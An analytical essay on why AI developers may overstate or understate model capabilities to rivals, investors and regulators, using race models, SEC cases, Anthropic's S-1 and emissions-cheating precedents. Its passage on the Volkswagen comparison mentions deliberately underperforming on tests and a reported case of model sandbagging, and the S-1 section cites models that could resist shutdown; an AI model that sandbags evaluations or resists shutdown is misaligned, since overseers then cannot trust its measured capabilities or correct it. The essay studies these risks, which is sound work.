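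| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both races are safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In the second race, where the teams are less hostile and cutting safety matters more than skill, it is safer for capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. The model doesn't include reports, so it covers the effects of secrecy and openness but not of false reporting.

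In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. The state with the better performance wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, and a 99 percent chance when m is 50. If small leads count for little, states have little reason to sacrifice safety for them.

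Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive (m above 6 in one of their examples). As in the earlier model, states either know capabilities or don't, and nobody reports them.

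Both models suggest that a race is most dangerous when the rivals think it is close. A laggard that exaggerates its progress could therefore increase the danger, while a leader that exaggerates its lead could reduce it if the laggard believes the claim and relaxes. But this may depend on how hostile the rivals are. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are highly hostile.

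*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that develop a product in two stages, without knowing whether the first stage is solvable. A firm that solves it can announce the solution, which earns a reward but gives its rival the technology, or keep quiet and start on the second stage alone. In equilibrium, firms announce an early success, conceal a later one, and quit after a long time without success.

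Hiding a success can lead a rival to quit, because the longer the rival goes without seeing one, the more it doubts that the first stage can be solved. Suppose firms can't fake a success, the stage has a 50 percent chance of being solvable, and a firm would take a year on average to solve it if so. If firms announce any success at this point and neither has done so after six months, each will put the chance that the stage is solvable at only 27 percent. A firm that succeeds shortly before its rival would quit therefore stays silent and waits for the rival to leave.

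In the simple race, hiding a lead made the laggard less likely to give up, but it has the opposite effect when the laggard doubts that the goal is possible at all. An AI developer that is first to achieve some capability may therefore have a strong reason not to publish its score, since rivals would learn from it that their own efforts could succeed.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk rises as the technology advances, and beyond a certain point each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point in any equilibrium. But if the news takes time to arrive, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops.

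When each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, somewhat faster news that a rival has stopped can give both a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Both stopping at once is then no longer an equilibrium, though still faster news restores it. In this model, news that a rival has stopped is always true, although silence is ambiguous. If a firm could falsely announce a pause, its rival would have less reason to stop on hearing the announcement.

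Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper from September 2026, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and a firm's top speed is 1. Firms avoid disaster if they pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research. But a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys the model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of

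(1 − g)L

before its rival can react. If g is 0.6, a lag of six months gives it a lead worth about ten weeks of work at top speed, while a lag of one month gives it less than two weeks.

When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. The firms hide their progress only because deployment takes time, and they can't report it falsely.

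### Bluffing and the missile gap

Research on military conflict deals more directly with misleading a rival. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) considers a small power that refuses weapons inspections so that a stronger opponent can't tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The doubt can deter the opponent, so the small power gets some of the benefit of the weapons without building them. An AI laggard could try something similar by hinting at a powerful unreleased model and refusing outside tests, perhaps without saying anything false.

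*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains why a strong state might hide its strength during negotiations, even though looking strong can get it better terms. If war follows, an opponent that underestimates the state will be less prepared. An AI leader planning a surprise launch has a similar reason to keep quiet about its progress.

A bluff can also provoke the rival it was meant to discourage. In October 1957, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union wanted the United States to believe that it was far behind in long-range missiles, so that the United States would avoid an arms build-up and give way on foreign policy. The US Air Force believed this and estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building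 missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

The Soviet Union was a laggard that claimed to be ahead, hoping to make its rival more likely to give up. The claim mainly made the rival more likely to speed up.

The boast probably explains less of the build-up than these figures suggest. The United States added more than 960 of its missiles after learning the truth, although earlier plans and budgets may account for some of them. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. This real achievement prompted President Eisenhower to give the American satellite programme higher priority. True reports of progress can therefore provoke a rival too, and the effect of the exaggeration is hard to separate from that of the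 satellite.

South Africa hid its progress on nuclear weapons. It assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990, but never tested one in public. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this secrecy helped it avoid a race with its rivals. The secrecy didn't remove all suspicion, since the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa after the country refused international inspections of its reactors.

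### An experiment on falling behind

If a developer exaggerates its lead, rivals may think they are further behind than they are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in that position. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved them forward by 1 step, while Unsafe development moved them forward by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. But the more often participants chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

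The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. It supported neither prediction the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after seeing these results. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 21 percent in another (p = 0.113). Only one version adjusts for the participant's first-round choice, and only the 26 percent result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. By the 26 percent estimate, a participant who would choose Unsafe half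 the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind.

Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, however, the coefficients imply that those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The opponent's behaviour had a clearer effect. In the same two versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round by roughly 80 to 90 percent.

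The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that overstating a lead makes rivals less careful. Participants could see what their opponents had chosen, and nobody could misreport their progress. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both companies and many other people. Because participants responded most consistently to their opponents' choices, a developer that falsely appears to cut corners on safety might do more harm than one that exaggerates its lead.

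### What rivals learn from confidential filings

Rivals can react only to what they find out, so a developer has little reason to mislead them in a confidential filing. If a filing has a 5 percent chance of leaking, hiding a lead from the well-funded laggard is worth 5 percent of $40 million, or $2 million. The $60 million in duties that a developer might avoid by understating its model's capabilities is a much stronger incentive.

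Leaks could be more common than that. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, and deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players may steal more readily than real companies do. A rival that stole a model's weights would learn far more from them than from a regulatory filing.

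Some information from confidential filings becomes public legally. The European Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so a rival that sees a new model there can usually infer that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much. Rivals learn little from this about a well-known model, but a little-known company's first appearance on the list could show them that it had become a serious competitor.

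California's summaries of safety incidents will be anonymous, but rivals may still guess who reported each incident. If there are five large developers, each can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. Details of the incident could narrow the list further, and everyone would recognise an attack as well known as the one on Hugging Face.

Rivals learn much more from the reports that developers must publish with new models. But California requires these reports only at deployment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivals would see the model's capability at that point anyway, so the reports don't inform them any sooner. Developers send summaries of the risks from using models internally earlier, but only to the state.

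Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could instead let an outside evaluator track their internal progress and reveal it before deployment. A state could do something similar by publishing part of what developers file in confidence. Rivals could then react sooner to a developer that was racing ahead, but developers would have more reason to distort their filings.

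## What developers tell investors and what they tell regulators

Investors read the same launch posts and system cards as rivals do, and a developer usually gains when investors believe its models are strong. Anthropic sold 956 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including private placements and shares sold by the founders, the offering raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. If an exaggerated claim had raised the share price by 1 percent, Anthropic would have received about $790 million more from the public sale. In the invented example used earlier, new legal duties cost $60 million, so a company about to list may gain far more by overstating its models' capabilities than by understating them.

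### Why capital rewards high claims

Developers commit to buying computing power years before they know what their models will earn. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $895 billion in such commitments, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. That is enough to cover the payments due within 12 months, but paying for the later commitments depends on future growth.

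Expected growth strongly affects a company's value. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the profit growth rate they expect. If r is 10 percent and a claim about the next model persuades investors to raise g from 5 to 6 percent, the company's value rises by 25 percent, even though this year's accounts are unchanged.

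Investors can learn to discount developers' claims. If developers usually inflate a test score by 10 points, investors may subtract 10 points from every score they see. An honest developer's model then looks 10 points worse than it is, so the developer has a reason to inflate its score too, even though investors' estimates are right on average.

### High claims without false numbers

A developer can choose which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores varies by chance from one benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer of one model runs 20 benchmarks, it can expect to lead by about 5.6 points on its best one. If it publishes only its best five, it can expect an average lead of about 3.6 points, which comes entirely from selection even though every score is accurate.

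The test set-up can affect a score even more. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores that day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent on one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available.

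OpenAI's claim fits the second score but not the first. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure, which an investor needs to compare Astra with a rival's model. But a customer who uses OpenAI's features gets a system closer to the one that scored 99.9 percent. A regulator worried about what Astra could do at its best should also want the higher figure. A developer could therefore show investors the 99.9 and regulators the 62.7. Neither document would contain a false number, but each audience would have the figure less suited to its purpose.

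Developers have the most latitude when reporting milestones, because they often define the milestones themselves. Terms such as "automated researcher" or "artificial general intelligence" have no agreed test, so a developer can announce that it has reached such a milestone and be right by its own definition.

### "AI washing" cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished companies for claiming to use AI that they didn't have or that didn't work as described, a practice known as AI washing. It settled its first two cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024. The table gives the SEC's account of these and several later cases.

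| Case | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts" | It could not support the first claim, and the second was false | $175,000 penalty |
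| Rimar Capital, 2024 | It had an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto assets | The platform did not exist as described | $310,000 in penalties for two executives; one also repaid about $214,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop; no fine |
| Founder of Nate, 2025 | The shopping app completed purchases automatically | Contract workers completed them by hand | Lawsuit seeking penalties, with parallel criminal charges |

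The fines are small compared with what a large developer could gain by exaggerating, but most of the companies fined were small too. Their false claims were also easier to disprove than a flattering benchmark score would be. An investigator could establish that Delphia's system did not use client data, but would find it much harder to prove that a real and powerful model was 10 points worse than its developer implied.

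The claims in the Presto and Nate cases are the closest to those that frontier developers make. Both cases concerned how much work a machine did without human help, and developers make similar claims about AI systems that carry out research. If a developer states what share of the work its system does unaided and its own records contradict that figure, the SEC already has precedents for treating the figure as fraud.

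### What securities law punishes

A misstatement to investors is unlawful only if it is material. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For uncertain events, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A 1 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion, so even an unlikely catastrophe could be material.

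Courts also excuse puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Anthropic's prediction that AI will transform the economy more than electricity did, which WGCU quotes from its prospectus, is probably too vague to support a lawsuit. The puffery defence is much weaker for a specific figure, as in "Claude leads 26 percent of our research." Opinions are partly protected. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis.

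The strictest rules apply to the registration statement, or S-1, which a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company knew. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

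| Document | Main rule | Fault needed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Section 11 | None, for the company | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price |
| Launch post or interview | SEC Rule 10b-5 | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Losses of investors who traded |
| System card | California's SB 53, for catastrophic risk; Rule 10b-5 if it misleads investors | SB 53 excuses statements that are both honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation under SB 53, plus any investor losses |
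| Confidential risk summary for California | SB 53 | As for the system card | $1 million per violation |

If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because of a false statement in its S-1, the loss on 956 million shares bought at $83 would be about $22 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages it owed by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Section 11 offers investors much less protection while the shares trade above their offering price. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, so a buyer at $83 had no loss to recover.

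This liability punishes claims that make shares too expensive, but someone who buys shares cheaply because the company understated its models has no grounds to complain. A seller might have grounds, as in *Basic*, where shareholders who had sold their shares after the company denied being in merger talks sued under Rule 10b-5. Still, a modest capability claim in an S-1 is weaker evidence that the company isn't holding something back than a modest claim about profits would be.

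Forecasts carry extra legal risk in an initial public offering. Since 1995, a statutory safe harbour has protected many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering from this protection. Courts may still decide that a specific warning kept a forecast from misleading anyone, so a company going public has a strong reason to write long and detailed warnings.

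### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (about 28 percent), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The equivalent section for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, took up 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15 percent), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

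The page count shows little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic listed ordinary risks, such as losing staff or depending on a few customers, along with risks specific to AI. It wrote that its models could resist shutdown, that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

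One risk factor concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. According to Mint, Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence about how much AI is speeding up its research comes from "lagging indicators". It also said it has "limited" ability to predict or track how quickly its models are improving, including any speed-up from its newest or unreleased models.

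Anthropic strengthened this passage a week later, in an amended filing on 2 November. It added that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also wrote that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This forecast rests on internal measurements and expectations for the next generation of models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the passage into Chinese. Anthropic had concluded that no existing model had reached that level, but it was still evaluating the data.

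The admission about the past matters legally because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a problem as only a possibility when it has already occurred. The statement "We may fail to notice an acceleration" could have been challenged on those grounds if Anthropic knew of a case in which it had failed to notice one.

The filing describes the acceleration as a danger, but also presents it to investors as a source of profit. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

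Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded firmer when trading began on 19 November, promising that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, WGCU reports. But thezvi concluded from the S-1 that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei's promise concerns delaying a particular model until it passes safety checks, and the S-1 concerns holding back while rivals advance. Together, they could reassure both investors worried about growth and regulators worried about safety.

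### Three statements about AI-driven research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude does this work under human supervision. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

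The first figure measures who leads the work, and the second measures how fast progress is. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of the time that research used to take. If Claude did its part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 percent as long as before, so it would go

1/0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To reach a twofold acceleration, the other 74 percent of the work would have to go almost 1.5 times as fast as well. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the research without coming near the threshold.

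The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's earlier claims, made in June, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If coding took up 40 percent of a research project and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go only 1/(0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. The amount of code may also be a poor measure of the amount of research, since some of the code may be unnecessary.

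The S-1 doesn't contradict either September statement directly. It concerns the uncertainty of the measurements, which affects the system card's finding more than the 26 percent figure. Suppose Anthropic measures progress as an average over six months, and the pace doubled two months ago. The average is then

(4 × 1 + 2 × 2)/6 ≈ 1.33,

so the company could honestly report no sustained doubling although one was under way. The word "sustained" makes such a delay more likely, because a doubling has to last for some time before it counts.

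A regulator who read only the system card's conclusion would have reason to be more confident than an investor who also read the amended S-1. The documents differ in emphasis and timing, which doesn't show that Anthropic misled either reader. But the amendment came six weeks after the system card. If Anthropic already knew in September that it had missed earlier accelerations, it should have said so alongside the finding, because readers need that information to judge how far to trust the finding.

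### OpenAI's research intern

*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

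OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

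In February, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High in this area, and it does not appear to have announced since then that any model has reached it. This can be consistent with the September announcement, because an intern that needs help with most half-day tasks is less capable than a mid-career engineer. The framework also concerns the effect on every researcher, whereas the milestone concerns what one system can do.

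But the gap between the definitions is narrow. An AI that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work is more than an intern in the ordinary sense, and a company could give every researcher a copy. If OpenAI relied on the AI intern's successes in public and on its need for help when deciding on safeguards, it would be using the same evidence to claim high capability to one audience and low capability to another. To rule this out, a reader would need the success rates with and without human help, measured the same way for both tests.

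### One message for several audiences

Economists have studied when a speaker with several audiences tells the truth. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) compares telling each audience separately with making one public statement, when messages are free to send and nobody can verify them.

Suppose a developer's capability is either high or low. If others believe it is high, the developer gains $50 million from investors but also takes on new regulatory duties. These duties cost $70 million if the capability is actually low, but $40 million if it is high, because the developer would then need some of the safeguards anyway. The amounts are invented, and the table shows what the developer gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

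| True capability | Told to investors only | Told to the regulator only | Told to both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gains $50 million | Loses $40 million | Gains $10 million |
| Low | Loses $50 million | Gains $70 million | Gains $20 million |

If the developer spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell investors that its capability was high and the regulator that it was low, so neither would learn anything. If it had to make a single public statement to both, it would do better by telling the truth, whether its capability was high or low. Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline.

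The result depends on the amounts. If duties cost a developer with high capability $80 million, it would lose $30 million overall by admitting that capability in public, so it would claim to have low capability. A second audience can also make a developer less honest. A developer might gladly tell a government testing institute about a weakness in private, because the institute can help fix it, but deny the weakness if investors were listening. This is the best argument for keeping some filings confidential. It doesn't apply well to a developer's overall level of capability, which the developer has reason to understate to the regulator and overstate to investors, though someone who could see both statements could compare them.

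Rivals, like regulators, can give a company a reason to be less open with investors. In *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, Newman and Sansing (1993) modelled a firm that wants its shareholders to have accurate information but also wants to keep a competitor out of its market. Because a precise and honest report could attract the competitor, the firm may give only a vague one, such as a broad range. An AI developer that says "we may soon reach" a threshold is being vague in a similar way, since investors learn that progress is fast without rivals learning how near the company is.

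Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, used a model to show that fear of competitors can make a firm's unaudited claims to investors credible. A firm that wants to raise capital is tempted to exaggerate demand for its product, but a high forecast also encourages competitors to expand. Investors can therefore believe a high forecast more readily when competitors are listening, because the forecast also exposes the firm to tougher competition.

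Rivals discourage an AI developer from exaggerating to investors only if they respond to strong claims by competing harder. If they give up instead, the developer benefits from exaggerating to both investors and rivals. The size of each effect also matters. Anthropic's public sale covered about 5 percent of the company by value. Overpricing the shares by 1 percent would bring in an extra $790 million, but provoking rivals would reduce the value of the whole company, and a loss of just over 0.05 percent would cancel the gain. A long-term owner therefore has a reason for restraint. An owner who plans to sell soon has less reason, because they may sell before rivals respond.

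### Whether warnings of danger are promotion

A company that warns its product may be too powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. The SEC rule it used permits little more than a bare notice, because American law restricts the promotion of shares before a company files publicly. Three days later, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned of a loss of human control and included the figures on Claude's coding. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware asked whether this was more marketing hype. An analyst at Constellation Research called it "great marketing" in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Boston 25 News wrote of the S-1 that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways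 Anthropic's main selling point.

Other readers thought the company was downplaying the danger. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Anthropic's June warning understated the risks of self-improving AI. thezvi thinks the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If warnings were simply good advertising, Anthropic would have little reason to tone them down in the document aimed most directly at investors.

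The warnings also carry risks for the developer. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits Anthropic placed on military uses of its models. That case shows the consequences of a safety policy more than those of a warning.

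In later lawsuits, a written warning protects the company against shareholders, who can't easily claim that nobody told them, but it also helps anyone whom a model injures, because it shows that the developer foresaw the harm. The warning may also put off some investors. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research says that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the company can keep growing.

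Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 after adding the passage on self-improvement, but this doesn't settle the question, because the same amendment reported third-quarter revenue up 47 percent on the previous quarter. Specific admissions are more informative than the general tone. A warning that future models may be extraordinarily powerful makes the company developing them look good, but it is harder to explain as advertising an admission that the company failed to notice how fast its own research was accelerating. Anthropic presents its control as a reason for customers to choose Claude, and the admission raises doubts about that control.

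## Lessons from false emissions reports

Investors and regulators can compare a developer's statements with one another, but they usually can't measure the model themselves. Pollution is easier to check, and in several cases researchers took their own readings, compared them with the official ones and worked out what had made the reports inaccurate.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car passes a laboratory exhaust test, in which it runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that made their emission controls work differently during testing so the cars would pass, as the Missouri Department of Natural Resources explains. In normal driving, they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant.

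Researchers found the discrepancy by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to use American diesel cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*). It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars, including two Volkswagens. In spring 2013, the university's team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them in California on a highway, on a mountain road and through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The team also tested the Volkswagens in the state regulator's laboratory. The table draws on the team's slides and its full report (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

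| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory (limit 0.044 grams per km) | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | No result | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat 14 to 55 times as much.

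The team had evidence against several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the researchers checked their portable instruments against the laboratory's. The laboratory test also includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, while the cars began the road tests with warm engines. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, however, so a short drive on a flat highway could have failed to reveal the problem.

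The large gap did not yet prove cheating, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. Its engineers admitted using a "defeat device" only on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report.

The US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that about 590,000 cars sold in the United States had defeat devices, which cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the National Law Review's *Volkswagen Agrees to Plead Guilty, Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). *The Volkswagen "Dieselgate" Clean Air Act Settlement* (2020) values the government's three consent decrees at more than $20 billion, including compensation for customers, or about $34,000 for each of the US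 cars.

A potential loss of $20 billion deters a company only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is high enough. If cheating had been worth a hypothetical $1 billion to Volkswagen, the expected gain would have exceeded the expected loss whenever the company put the chance of detection below 5 percent. Volkswagen also had reason to expect a much smaller penalty. Carder and colleagues note that it settled an earlier American case over defeat devices for $120,000 in 1974.

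After the admission, the EPA tested other diesel cars for defeat devices. In November 2015, it alleged that Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines emitted nine times the permitted amount, according to the Congressional Research Service. ICCT (2014) had reported that a European working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars, and the EU began requiring them in 2017. Carder and colleagues also suggested "surprise" laboratory tests with driving patterns that manufacturers don't know in advance.

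AI developers can prepare for a known test too. A developer could train a model to fail questions in the format of a public biology test while leaving its knowledge of biology intact. A model may also underperform without its developer intending it, as in the sandbagging that Apollo Research found in GPT-5.3-Codex. Evaluators could make both kinds of underperformance harder by using unfamiliar tasks that don't look like tests.

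The road test is harder to copy for AI models. Anyone could buy a Jetta, and a gram per kilometre means the same on a highway as in a laboratory. Outsiders can use a released model, but rarely the version without safeguards. The model also usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the test and alter the model. A capability score also depends on how evaluators elicit the capability and score the results. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon changed about 24-fold depending on how it counted cheating. A gap that large between two measurements of a car's exhaust would suggest a defeat device, but two honest evaluators could get results that far apart for the same model. If an outsider gets a much higher score than the developer published, that is good evidence that the model is more capable than the report implied, but not that the developer knew.

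### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors wrote down false pollution readings. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that some auditors never took all the required measurements.

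The researchers worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
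- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules near the end of the experiment. The table shows how many readings for particulate matter (tiny particles in the air) were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
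|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

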